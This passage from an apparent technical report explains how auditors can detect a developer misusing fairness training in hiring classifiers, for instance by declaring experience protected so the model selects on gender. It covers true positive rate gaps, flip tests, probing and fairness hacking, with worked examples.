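Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that bans on employer credit checks lowered the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points. In the working-paper version, they also report that involuntary separations, such as dismissals, rose by 4 points among Black new hires. Campaigners had expected the bans to help Black applicants, who have lower credit scores on average. Bartik and Nelson explain the result by how much an employer learns from a credit report compared with other evidence. They estimate that interviews and other screening tools are noisier for Black applicants, which makes credit reports relatively more informative about them.

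Suppose quality has a variance of 100 in both groups. A credit report measures it with an error variance of 100 for everyone, while an interview has an error variance of 100 for white applicants and 400 for Black applicants. Under the formula for Phelps's employer, an employer with both sources can detect 67% of the variation in quality among white applicants and 56% among Black applicants. Without the credit report, the figures are 50% and 20%. If the employer hires only from the top of the list, fewer Black applicants are therefore hired without the report, as happened to women in the earlier example. The calculation doesn't use the groups' average credit scores.

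Clifford and Shoag mention earlier research suggesting that credit scores are unrelated to how well people do their jobs. If that were entirely true, hiding the scores should not have led to more dismissals. Either the scores carry some information about some workers, or the rise in separations has another cause.

Drug testing reverses the experiment by giving employers information they didn't have. Wozniak (2015), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, compared states that passed laws encouraging or discouraging tests. Laws in favour of testing raised Black employment in the industries that test by 7% to 30%, and relative wages by 1.4% to 13%, with the largest changes among low-skilled Black men. The ranges are wide partly because the comparison states differ. For low-skilled Black men, Chicago Policy Review's *The Results Are In* (2013) gives 7% to 10%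 compared with states that had no such law, and 30% compared with states that restricted testing. The smaller figures better show the effect of a testing law by itself.

In Wozniak's interpretation, employers had assumed Black applicants were more likely to use drugs, and testing let non-users prove they were drug-free. Without tests, employers seem to have hired white women instead. Wozniak's estimates don't appear to have faced a challenge like the one to Doleac and Hansen's, but they rest on a similar comparison between states and could have similar weaknesses.

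More information doesn't always change who gets hired. Doleac and Hansen describe a study by David Autor and David Scarborough of a national firm that introduced a personality test. Minority applicants scored lower on the test, but the racial mix of the firm's staff stayed the same, and the new recruits were more productive. Apparently the managers had already assumed a difference about as large as the one in the test scores.

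### How far this carries over to classifiers

All of these restrictions work like a use penalty, because they leave employers free to use everything else. They are therefore better evidence about a developer who deletes the experience column than about ADS and its dependence penalty. The equivalent of a dependence penalty would be a law requiring employers to call back people with and without records at the same rate. Even that might not have done much about race, because an employer could almost comply while keeping the whole racial gap. With the survey's conviction rates and equal numbers of Black and white applicants, an employer that called back 11% of Black men and 15% of white men would call back 12.8% of men with records and 13.1% of men without.

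Ban-the-box laws also only delay an employer's access to criminal records. An employer who doesn't want to guess can interview more people and check their records later, at some cost. A classifier without the experience column never gets that information, which is a reason to expect it to rely on proxies more than employers do.

Hiding criminal records also had a different purpose from hiding experience from a model that selects engineers. Legislators hid records because they thought employers rejected people for convictions that had no bearing on the job, and men with records did get more callbacks, as legislators intended. One can reasonably think that benefit justifies some drawbacks. It is hard to say the same about hiding engineers' experience, because the people who gain are on average less able to do the work.

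Some defenders of the laws reject this argument entirely. NELP's *Ban-the-Box "Statistical Discrimination" Studies Draw the Wrong Conclusions*, from an American workers' rights group, stresses that employers acted on false beliefs, which is hardly a rational response to missing data. OnLabor's *Criminal Records Exclusion Rational Discrimination and Ban the Box* cites legal scholarship from the early 2000s showing that arguing against a law because it backfires could equally threaten the basic bans on race and sex discrimination. Both are fair points about who is to blame when a legislature hides a record and an employer then discriminates. They don't excuse a developer who declares experience protected, because the developer both hides the information and trains the model that replaces it.

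The largest difference is that people act on beliefs rather than fitting data as a classifier does. Suppose a developer took callbacks from before the ban, with applicants having records at the rates in the survey, and trained a model after deleting the record column. If race were the only other feature, the model would predict a callback rate of 12.6% for white applicants and 11.4% for Black applicants. That gap of about 1 point is barely larger than the gap when employers could see records, and far smaller than the 4-point gap that real employers produced after the ban. If the model also had the GED column, it would rely on that more than on race to make up for the missing record.

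Even a small gap in predictions can determine who is selected if the model ranks applicants and the company selects those at the top, because every white applicant then ranks above every Black applicant who otherwise looks the same. The training data may also already contain the exaggeration. A model trained on callbacks from after the ban would learn the 4-point gap from its labels, and its developer would see only that it predicts recruiters' decisions well.

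## Measuring the true positive rate gap, and for which attribute

A model that has replaced experience with gender can still predict recruiters' decisions fairly well, so accuracy is a poor check for the misuse. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues proposed measuring "the difference in True Positive Rate (TPR) when the protected attribute is changed". This can expose the misuse only if the auditor measures the difference for a demographic attribute. Read literally, "the protected attribute" means the one the developer declared protected, which in a misuse case is experience.

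### How the gap works

The measure comes from De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, the study that created the Biographies dataset. They asked whether a program that identifies people's occupations, as a recruiting tool might, recognises men and women equally well. For each gender g and occupation y, they defined

TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y)

Gap(g, y) = TPR(g, y) − TPR(other gender, y)

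G is the person's gender, Y is their real occupation and Ŷ is the classifier's prediction. P(A | B) means the probability of A among cases where B is true. The TPR for female surgeons is therefore the share of female surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons.

The researchers searched a public archive of web pages for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They used pronouns to identify each subject's gender. They removed the first sentence, which named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text. One classifier used only which words appeared (a *bag of words*), one used the average of the lists of numbers that represent each word's meaning, and one was a neural network that processed the words in order. They trained each classifier twice, once with first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" left in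 the text and once with them removed.

With the full text, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 points for women. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons whom the classifier recognised. In general, the group's share among the people correctly recognised is

share in the occupation × group's TPR / overall TPR

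If a recruiter contacted only the surgeons whom the classifier recognised, women would be an even smaller minority among them than among surgeons overall. Across occupations, the correlation between women's gap and their share of the occupation was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers, so each gender tended to have the lower true positive rate in occupations where it was already rare. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated repeated rounds in which the people correctly recognised in one round became the candidates for the next, and the minority kept shrinking.

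A model with no true positive rate gap for a desirable outcome satisfies *equality of opportunity*, a standard that Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. It requires that qualified people have the same chance of getting the outcome, whatever their group. The model may still select more men than women if more men are qualified.

With many classes, an auditor needs a way to combine the gaps. Ravfogel and colleagues used the root mean square, where C is the set of classes:

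Gap_RMS(g) = √( (1/|C|) × Σ Gap(g, y)² )

Squaring the gaps keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling. If a hiring model with two classes, "hired" and "not hired", selects every man and rejects every woman, men's TPR is 100 points higher than women's for "hired" and 100 points lower for "not hired". The average of those gaps is zero, but their root mean square is 100.

### Why comparing people by experience gives the wrong answer

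The ADS paper writes its proposed measure as the true positive rate gap for z, the attribute declared protected. In a misuse case where z is experience, an auditor who follows the notation will compare experienced applicants with inexperienced ones. The researchers presumably meant the demographic attribute that the classifier might fall back on, but an automated audit that takes its attribute from the training settings would make the same mistake.

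In one of the two invented populations of 1,000 applicants, the labels are accurate and men have more experience. In the other, men and women have equal experience, but the labels are biased towards men. In both, a model that loses access to experience can switch from selecting the experienced applicants (the experience rule) to selecting every man and no women (the all-men rule).

With accurate labels, the experience rule selects all 450 qualified people who have experience and none of the 50 who don't, so the true positive rate gap by experience is 100 points. The all-men rule selects 315 of the 450 (70%) and 15 of the 50 (30%), which cuts the gap to 40 points. An auditor who measured only the gap by experience would conclude that the fairness training had worked well.

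Comparing men with women gives the opposite result. The experience rule selects 315 of the 330 qualified men (95.5%) and 135 of the 170 qualified women (79.4%), a gap of 16 percentage points. Under the all-men rule, the gap is 100 points.

With biased labels, a true positive is someone whom past recruiters hired and the model selects. The recruiters hired 300 men, 225 of them experienced, and 200 women, 175 of them experienced. The experience rule therefore has a TPR of 75% for men and 87.5% for women. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with a plus sign where experienced people or men have the higher TPR.

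| | Accurate labels: experience rule | Accurate labels: all-men rule | Biased labels: experience rule | Biased labels: all-men rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap by experience | +100 | +40 | +100 | −18.75 |
| Gap by gender | +16 | +100 | −12.5 | +100 |

The gap by experience can also be the same for a discriminatory rule and an even-handed one. In the population with accurate labels, imperfect scrubbing might produce either of two equally accurate rules. One selects 70% of men and 30% of women, and the other selects 58% of experienced applicants and 42% of the rest. Both have a 16-point gap by experience, but the gap by gender is 40 points for the first rule and only about 2.6 points for the second.

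An auditor therefore has to measure the gap for demographic attributes that the developer did not declare protected, and not only for gender. Age usually predicts experience much better than gender does, so a model that can no longer use experience might well rely on age first.

### Why the auditor needs a second model

The experience rule has a 16-point gap by gender even though it treats men and women identically. It misses qualified people without experience, who make up 21% of the qualified women and only 5% of the qualified men. A threshold of, say, 10 points would flag this legitimate rule as well as the misuse.

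A better threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the normal size of the gap depends on the data. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this with tweets labelled happy or sad, half of them in African American English. They kept the totals fixed and changed only how many of the happy tweets were in that dialect.

| Happy tweets in African American English | TPR gap, ordinary training | TPR gap after null-space projection |
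|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Even when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, ordinary training left a gap of 19 points. At 80% it was more than twice that.

The auditor should train the same kind of model on the same data without the declaration and compare the two models' true positive rate gaps. In the population with accurate labels, the gap by gender goes from 16 points without the declaration to 100 with it. With biased labels, it goes from −12.5 to 100, a change of 112.5 points that reverses its direction. The auditor should keep the sign, because a change from −12.5 to +12.5 would otherwise look like no change.

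This comparison detects harm to a demographic group but does not detect the misuse itself. Suppose a dependence penalty on experience works perfectly in the population with accurate labels, and the model ends up selecting people effectively at random. If it selects half the applicants, men and women both have a TPR of 50%. The TPR gap by gender falls from 16 points to zero, and accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. The model is now useless for hiring, but only the loss of accuracy would suggest that the developer had removed something relevant.

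A larger gap also doesn't prove that the model has started to use gender. Removing experience could lower women's TPR because the rest of their files contains less evidence of ability, as may have happened to Black applicants when states banned credit checks. The women the model wrongly rejects are harmed either way. The auditor needs another test to find out whether gender itself changes the decisions.

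### Changing the applicant instead of comparing groups

The phrase "when the protected attribute is changed" could refer to either the TPR gap or a *flip test*. The TPR gap compares different people, such as qualified men and qualified women. A flip test changes one attribute of each person, holds the rest fixed, and counts the decisions that change.

In both invented populations, flipping gender changes none of the 1,000 decisions under the experience rule and all 1,000 under the all-men rule. This result is clearer than the true positive rate gap because the experience rule scores exactly zero. But choosing the wrong attribute is even more misleading with this test than with the gap. Flipping experience changes every decision under the experience rule and none under the all-men rule, so the misuse looks like a complete success.

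De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran a flip test. They removed first names from the test biographies, swapped the remaining gender words, such as "he" and "she", and ran the classifiers again. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2% with averaged word meanings and 4.6% with the neural network. Some of the errors followed stereotypes. The bag-of-words classifier recognised some female rappers only after the swap, and before it had labelled 14.7% of them as models. It had labelled 7.1% of the male paralegals in the same position as attorneys.

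A flip test needs no labels, since the auditor only checks whether the decision changes. It can also detect a use of gender that leaves no TPR gap. Suppose that, in the population with accurate labels, a model selects everyone with experience plus 78% of the women without it. Men and women both have a TPR of about 95.5%, so the gap is zero. Yet flipping gender would change about 39% of decisions, because the model selects inexperienced applicants only if they are women. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly found that their neural network gave weight to the word "women" even for occupations with little or no gap, and they concluded that using gender information doesn't necessarily produce a gap.

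### When the two tests disagree

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, compared the two approaches directly. Their *statistical* gap is the one that De-Arteaga and colleagues defined. For the *causal* gap, a program makes a male and a female version of every biography by swapping gender words. The gap is the TPR on the female versions minus the TPR on the male versions:

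Causal gap(y) = P(Ŷ = y | do(G = female), Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | do(G = male), Y = y)

The word "do" means the program sets the gender, instead of selecting people who already have it. The causal gap differs slightly from a count of changed decisions. If the swap makes the classifier recognise one female surgeon and miss another, two decisions change but the gap stays the same.

They trained two language models, BERT and ALBERT, on the Biographies data. They kept the first sentence of each biography and blanked out the occupation, which helped the models reach about 95% accuracy. For nearly every occupation, the causal gap was closer to zero than the statistical one. The table shows root-mean-square gaps for BERT in percentage points. (The formula printed in the paper omits the square, presumably by mistake.)

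| Training | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| With gender-swapped copies added | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| With examples reweighted | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| With both | 4.6 | 0.1 |

Reweighting reduced both gaps by making some training examples count more than others, so that gender and occupation were unrelated overall. Adding gender-swapped copies nearly eliminated the causal gap but barely reduced the statistical gap. A developer who had declared experience protected could therefore also add gender-swapped copies, pass a flip test on gender, and still have a model that recognises a far smaller share of qualified women than of qualified men.

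The two gaps can point in opposite directions. In a bag-of-words model, female pastors had a TPR 1.3 points higher than male pastors, but changing the same biographies from male to female lowered the TPR by 8.8 points. In detecting toxic online comments, BERT flagged toxic comments about women 2.8 points less often than those about men, but rewriting a toxic comment to be about a woman made it 2.3 points more likely to be flagged. Reweighting raised this causal gap to 4.9 points. An auditor who reports only one of the two gaps could name the wrong group as disadvantaged.

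### Clues that a flip test leaves in place

Much of the disagreement between the TPR gap and the flip test comes from proxies. Suppose a hiring model doesn't receive gender but does receive a hobby that 90% of men and 10% of women list, whether or not they are qualified. If the model selects everyone who lists the hobby, the TPR is 90% for men and 10% for women. The flip test doesn't detect this 80-point gap, because there is no gender entry to change and the hobby stays the same.

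Chen and colleagues deliberately created a version of this situation by setting the weight on every listed gender word in the bag-of-words model to zero. The causal gap necessarily became exactly zero for all 28 occupations, because the model now scored the male and female versions identically. The statistical gap remained for most occupations.

Deleting the words before training doesn't solve the problem either. After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted them, a new classifier could still tell men's biographies from women's 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, in a sample where chance was 50%. The best remaining clues included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the occupation network gave "women" more weight than before the deletion. The TPR gaps shrank but remained large for some occupations. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, found much the same with a newer language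 model, where removing gender indications lowered the root-mean-square gap only from 14.3 points to 11.2.

A more thorough flip would change the proxies too. Avitan and colleagues altered gender inside a biography's representation, then used a language model to turn the result back into text. After one such change, human readers judged 82% of the women's biographies to be about men. But the method changed more than gender. When it rewrote a male lawyer's biography as a woman's, one version moved the lawyer into family law. When it rewrote male doctors' biographies as women's, it often replaced "Dr." with "Ms". If a hiring model rejected the rewritten lawyer, the auditor couldn't tell whether her gender or her new specialty was the cause.

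The conversion back to text also adds errors. Occupation classifiers were 81.5% accurate when trained on biographies converted with no change of gender, compared with 86.4% when trained on the originals. An auditor who uses gender-flipped texts should therefore compare them with unflipped texts that have gone through the same conversion.

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, skip the conversion and give the altered representation directly to the classifier. Their method replaces only the part of the representation that a linear probe could use to detect gender, substituting what one would expect for a person of the other gender whose representation is otherwise the same.

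They tested the method on invented sentences about people's moods, for which they could write real gender-swapped versions. When the training data did not link gender and mood, the classifier gave the altered representation and the gender-swapped sentence the same answer 83% of the time. When the data strongly linked them, agreement fell to 72%. This is a serious weakness for auditing hiring models, because auditors most need the test when gender and the labels are linked.

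De-Arteaga and colleagues had already warned against over-interpreting word swaps. A swap shows what the classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's words, but not what it would predict if the person had been the other gender, since that person might have had a different career and written a different biography. The narrower result is still useful for detecting the misuse. If flipping gender changes many more decisions after the declaration than before, the model has started to base decisions on gender itself. If flipping gender has no effect but the TPR gap has grown, proxies are a likely explanation, and the auditor has to look at the other features.

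### Biased and missing labels

Measuring the TPR gap means treating the labels as the truth about who deserves a positive decision. But ADS is meant for records of human decisions, which are often biased, so its proposed check depends on the same records that made fairness training necessary.

The experience rule treats men and women the same, but in the population with biased labels its TPR is 12.5 points higher for women, so it appears to favour them. The recruiters had hired more inexperienced men than inexperienced women, and the rule rejects all inexperienced applicants, which lowers men's TPR more. If the recruiters had hired 80% of experienced applicants and 20% of the rest regardless of gender, the rule's TPR would be 80% for both.

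Biased labels can also hide discrimination. A model that reproduced every past decision would have a TPR of 100% for both men and women, so its gap would be zero, even though it would select 60% of the men and 40% of the women and the two groups have the same experience. Demographic parity, which ignores the labels, would show this 20-point difference. But it would also show a 32-point difference for a perfect model in the population with accurate labels, where more men are qualified. Interpreting either measure therefore requires knowing how the labels were produced.

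An employer could wait and label people by how well they do the job. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) study how to choose among classifiers while cases are still arriving. They point out that a model's selection rates are available immediately, but equality of opportunity can be updated only once the true labels arrive. Their experiments use the gap in selection rates. In hiring, many labels never arrive, because an employer doesn't learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. An auditor most needs to know about these rejected applicants, because a qualified woman whom the model rejects lowers women's measured TPR only if someone records that she was qualified.

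### Small groups

Only people who truly belong to the class count towards a TPR, so the useful sample is much smaller than the test set. If a group has n such people and a TPR of p, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two groups' variances.

In the population with accurate labels, which has 330 qualified men and 170 qualified women, the experience rule's gap of 16 points has a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points. With a tenth as many applicants, the margin would be about 20 points, and the auditor couldn't tell a 16-point gap from zero. The jump to 100 points under the all-men rule would still be obvious, but the gap would probably change less with real models.

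The root mean square also tends to overstate gaps when groups are small, because squaring makes random errors add up instead of cancelling. If 28 occupations had no real gap but each estimate had a typical error of 5 points, the root mean square would be about 5 points. Rapper, the rarest occupation in the 2019 Biographies data, had 1,406 biographies, with only about 350 in the test set before any division by gender. Comparing two models on the same test set helps, since much of the error affects both, but it doesn't remove the problem.

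Training adds more variation. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) tested three fairness methods on nine datasets and repeated each test with 100 different divisions into training and test data. The same method often improved fairness with one division and worsened it with another. The uncertainty in the fairness measures was usually about ten times that in accuracy, and it grew as one group became rarer. So an auditor who trains one model with the declaration and one without may see a difference that comes only from chance. Training each model several times, on different divisions of the data, gives a much safer comparison.

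### When nobody recorded gender

Agrawal and colleagues assume that everyone's group is known, but acknowledge that this often isn't true in practice. The misuse makes the problem worse, because a developer who declares experience protected needs only experience data for the training, and may truthfully say that the company never recorded anyone's gender, race or age. If the developer had declared gender protected, the training would have required gender data that an auditor could then use.

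The auditor could infer gender from names or pronouns, as researchers did for the Biographies data, but random mistakes make the gap look smaller. If the auditor assigns a random 10% of men and 10% of women to the wrong gender, the measured gap falls from 100 points to about 77 under the all-men rule with accurate labels, and from 16 to about 12 under the experience rule. Mistakes that aren't random could distort the comparison in either direction, for instance if the auditor's program misreads names more often in one ethnic group than in another.

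A flip test partly avoids this problem. If the model takes gender as an input, an auditor with access to the model can run every application once as a man's and once as a woman's, without knowing the applicant's real gender. If the model receives gender only through proxies, the test will miss their effect, and the auditor will still need the demographic data that the company doesn't have.

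## Other checks on a declared attribute

Before measuring any true positive rate gap, an auditor who can see the training settings and data can investigate which attribute the developer declared protected and whether it mattered for the job. The gap shows which group the model's decisions disadvantage, but neither of those facts.

### Inspecting the declaration

A column named "gender" may contain four bands of experience. The auditor should therefore compare its values with the applicants' records and ask the developer why they declared it protected.

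The auditor can then measure how well the declared attribute predicts the outcome. In the invented population with accurate labels, a model given only an applicant's experience classifies 90% of people correctly, compared with 66% for a model given only gender and 50% for guessing. A developer needs a very good reason to remove such a strong predictor.

Experience predicts the outcome equally well among men alone and among women alone. It would predict nothing within either group if it were only a proxy for gender, as a well-meaning developer might argue. The auditor should also compare men and women with the same experience. In this population, they are equally likely to be qualified. In the population with biased labels, recruiters hired men 20 percentage points more often at each level of experience, which is a good reason to declare gender protected instead of experience.

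An attribute can predict the labels without being relevant, as gender can when recruiters prefer men, and as background colour did in the training images of handwritten digits. The auditor should therefore ask someone who knows the job whether the attribute is relevant and, where possible, test it against an outcome other than the recruiters' decisions, such as later performance at work.

### Turning the penalty off

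The auditor can see what the declaration did by retraining the model with the penalty's strength (λ1 and λ2 in ADS) set to zero, or with a deleted column restored. Changing the penalty's strength in a finished model has no effect, because the penalty acts only during training. The auditor then compares the two models' accuracy and runs a flip test on gender.

The table shows the best rule each penalty allows in the two invented populations, if the penalty fully achieves its aim. "Flips" is the share of decisions that change when the auditor changes the applicant's gender.

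| Declared attribute and penalty | Accurate labels: accuracy | Accurate labels: flips | Biased labels: accuracy | Biased labels: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gender, use penalty | 90% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gender, dependence penalty | 74% | 29% | 80% | 0% |
| Experience, use penalty | 66% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Experience, dependence penalty | 50% | 0% if it selects at random | 60% | 100% |

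Declaring experience protected lowers accuracy by at least 20 points in every case, and usually makes the model select on gender alone. But honestly declaring gender protected can also lower accuracy. With accurate labels, a dependence penalty on gender requires the model to select equal shares of men and women, although more men are experienced. One of the best rules selects all 150 experienced women and only 150 of the 350 experienced men. This rule lowers accuracy by 16 points and uses gender to favour women.

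A loss of accuracy or a new use of gender therefore doesn't prove misuse. A large loss together with a new preference for the group that past recruiters favoured is more suspicious. Misuse doesn't always produce that pattern, because a classifier that no longer receives experience may favour women, as in the earlier linear example.

The comparison requires the training data, the code and enough computing time to train each version several times. It can also miss existing harm. If the model already selected only men before the developer declared experience protected, turning off the penalty will not change that.

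### Probing for demographic information

A probe can test whether a model's representations contain information about gender, race or age, regardless of which attributes the developer declared protected. The auditor needs the model's representations of a sample of people and those people's demographic attributes. A high score is easy to mistake for proof that the model uses an attribute, but a model can store information it never uses.

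Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some models only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. In one type of model, a probe could still tell past from present 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% when the training sentences had mixed tenses and 50% by chance. Much of this information came from the pretrained lists of numbers that represented each word at the start of training. When the researchers started from random numbers instead, the probe's accuracy for the same type of model fell from 83.7% to 60.1%.

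Hiring models built on pretrained language models have the same problem. In the ADS experiments, a probe recovered gender from BERT's representations of biographies almost perfectly before any training on occupations. An auditor who treats a successful probe as evidence of misuse would therefore find misuse in nearly every model that processes text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing and not affect the decision.

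Tschantz draws the same distinction for proxies. A feature has the *capacity* to act as a proxy if it can recreate the target, whether or not the model uses it that way. So many features have some capacity that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any of them a proxy. He suggests focusing on the features with the most capacity, or those with other signs of proxy discrimination, such as an effect on the decisions.

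*Amnesic probing* tests for use by removing the information and measuring what happens to the task, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes. For a hiring model, the procedure could be:

1. Remove gender from every representation, for example by null-space projection.
2. Give the altered representations to the unchanged classifier and count the decisions that change.
3. Remove the same number of randomly chosen directions from the original representations and count again.

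The random removal provides a baseline, because any damage to a representation will change some decisions. Only changes beyond that baseline suggest that the classifier used gender. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts the main finding of the amnesic-probing research, that ordinary probe scores did not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

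Amnesic probing can remove more than the intended attribute, because a probe for one attribute often picks up correlated ones too, as Kumar and colleagues showed. If men in the data have more experience than women, removing gender may also remove some information about experience, and the decisions may change for that reason. The auditor should check that experience is as easy to recover after the removal as before.

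A probe that fails to recover the attribute can be more informative than one that succeeds. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) shows that, in its setup, a classifier satisfies demographic parity and equality of opportunity if its representation contains no information about the attribute. The demographic parity result holds generally, because the classifier has no information with which to tell the groups apart.

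Output that contains no information about gender does not guarantee equality of opportunity when gender and the labels are linked. The rule that selects 150 experienced men and 150 experienced women selects 30% of each group, so its output does not reveal gender, but its true positive rate is 41% for men and 79% for women. A probe may also fail only because it is too weak, and the 2018 paper acknowledges that removing an attribute completely is far from easy.

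Looking inside a model can still reveal things that don't show in its outputs. In the hiring test from *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, moving a model's activations along a direction that represents expertise noticeably changed its hiring decisions. Internal signals that affected hiring differed by race and gender even where the decisions did not directly show a difference. Such a signal could determine the decision if a developer removed the information that had outweighed it.

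Comparing a model's internals before and after a training step can also help locate the cause of a bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* found that alignment training shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds, and those of gender and race towards higher odds. An auditor could similarly compare the internals of models trained with and without the fairness penalty.

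### Disparity that job-relevant features do not explain

A legitimate hiring rule can select more men than women if more men have the required experience. In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) separate this kind of disparity from the rest. They call a feature *critical* if the job requires the model to give it a lot of weight. Disparity is *exempt* if the critical features account for it and *non-exempt* if they don't. They assume somebody has already decided which features are critical.

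The simplest version of the test compares selection rates for men and women with the same critical features. In the population with accurate labels, selecting every experienced applicant selects 70% of men and 30% of women, but the rates are equal for men and women with the same experience. If the model selects all men and no women, the rates differ by 100 points at each level of experience. This test distinguishes the two rules more clearly than the true positive rate gap, which was 16 points for the legitimate rule, and it needs neither labels nor a second model.

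Dutta and colleagues' main example is a company that hires software engineers using a coding test, which is critical, and an aptitude test, which is not:

coding test = G + U₁

aptitude test = U₂

model's score = G + U₁ + U₂

G is 1 for men and 0 for women. U₁ (coding ability) and U₂ (knowledge) are both unrelated to gender. Men score one point higher on average, so the model violates statistical parity, but the difference counts as exempt because all of it comes through the coding test.

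If the extra point for men is in the aptitude test instead, the model's score has the same formula and the same gap between men and women, but the disparity is non-exempt. The true positive rate gap can still be zero if past recruiters used the same biased score, because it is zero for any model that reproduces their decisions perfectly.

Calling the first case "exempt" is generous, because a man still scores higher than a woman with the same coding ability. The test checks only whether the difference comes through an approved feature, not whether that feature is a fair measure.

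#### A parity penalty that removes the wrong feature

Dutta and colleagues simulated a model that chooses who sees an advertisement for a reporting job that requires good English. The protected attribute is whether someone is a native English speaker. The critical feature is a score for online writing samples, and the other features are browsing history and how close the person lives. Native speakers score higher on writing and browsing, while distance is unrelated to language. Penalizing violations of statistical parity significantly reduced the weight the model gave to the writing score.

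For example, suppose the original model is linear and gives writing score, browsing history and distance a weight of 1 each, and that writing and browsing are equally linked to native speech. A very strong parity penalty reduces the writing and browsing weights to zero, leaving only distance. If the penalty instead applies to the link between the model's output and native speech among people with the same writing score, the model drops browsing history and keeps the writing score.

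Even when a developer honestly declares a suitable attribute protected, the fairness penalty can also remove a job requirement linked to it. An auditor who checks only whether the declared attribute is demographic will miss this.

#### Disparity that averages hide

In another of their examples, a company shows an advertisement for a software job to men with high coding scores and women with low ones. Half of each group scores high, so half the men and half the women see the advertisement, but no high-scoring woman does. Dutta and colleagues call this *masked* disparity. An auditor can detect it by comparing men and women with the same coding score, but only if the auditor knows to use that score.

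A small change to the example shows why no measure based only on observed data can always give the right answer. Suppose the scoring software reversed the women's results by mistake, so the able women have low scores. The model has learned to correct the mistake and shows the advertisement to every able person. The records of gender, scores and decisions are the same as before, but the decisions no longer discriminate.

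Dutta and colleagues list six conditions for a measure of non-exempt disparity. One requires the measure to be zero when gender has no causal influence on the decision, as with the reversed scores. Another requires it to detect masked disparity, as in the original case. An *observational* measure uses only the recorded data, so it gives the same number for both cases. No observational measure can therefore satisfy all six conditions, so the auditor has to know how the scores came about.

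They therefore offer several approximations. One, *unique information*, counts only the information about gender that the decision contains and the critical features don't. It never gives a false alarm when gender has no causal influence, but it misses all masked disparity. Another, *conditional mutual information*, measures the link between gender and decisions among people with the same critical features. It detects the original advertisement if coding score is on the critical list, but gives a false alarm for the reversed scores. In a simulation with unbiased labels, a training penalty based on this measure significantly reduced accuracy and slightly increased the disparity it was meant to reduce.

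This test also depends heavily on which features are listed as critical. If a developer lists every feature, the non-exempt disparity is zero by definition.

### Choosing the attributes after seeing the results

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes how people can make a model look fair or unfair by choosing what to report. In *intra-metric* fairness hacking, they keep one measure and add or drop sensitive attributes. In *inter-metric* fairness hacking, they keep the attribute and try different measures until one gives the desired result. The name comes from "p-hacking", in which researchers try many analyses and report only those with statistically significant results.

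The misuse happens in training, but a developer can combine it with these practices when evaluating the model. After declaring experience protected, the developer could report the gap by experience, which fell from 100 to 40 points in the earlier example, and leave out the gap by gender.

Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that was equally accurate for everyone. Some attributes still showed a gap by chance, so anyone free to choose among them could argue either that the algorithm was biased or that it wasn't.

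They then trained a classifier to predict healthcare use from a US medical survey and examined 134 attributes. The gap in true positive rate by race was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 23.8), but correcting for testing 134 attributes widened the interval to include zero. The 8.4-point gap in statistical parity remained significant. Of 12 measures, eight indicated bias against Black people and four against white people.

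The correction prevents false alarms, but it also widens the interval. Correcting for 134 attributes instead of one makes it about 1.8 times as wide. A developer could misuse this by adding a hundred irrelevant attributes to the analysis so that a real gap by gender is no longer significant.

Meding and Hagendorff's most useful countermeasure for this problem is to fix the list of attributes, with reasons, before analysing the data. They also recommend:

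- reporting confidence intervals, corrected for the number of attributes tested
- considering whether a gap is large enough to matter, as well as whether it is significant
- justifying the choice of fairness measure
- labelling unplanned analyses as exploratory
- registering the plan in advance with a neutral party

To guard against this misuse, the plan should name both the attribute the developer will declare protected in training and the demographic attributes the auditor will test. This would expose a developer who tried several declarations and kept the one with the best fairness score. It would not stop a developer who planned from the start to declare experience protected, but a reviewer would see that choice before the model was in use.

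*One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes a *multiverse analysis*, which repeats the work under every plausible combination of choices and reports all the results. With gender, race, age and experience as candidates, there are 16 combinations of attributes to declare, including none. If the model gives gender far more weight whenever experience is declared, the auditor has found that declaring experience is responsible. Each extra candidate doubles the number of combinations, so large models soon require a lot of compute to test this way.

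### What documentation can record

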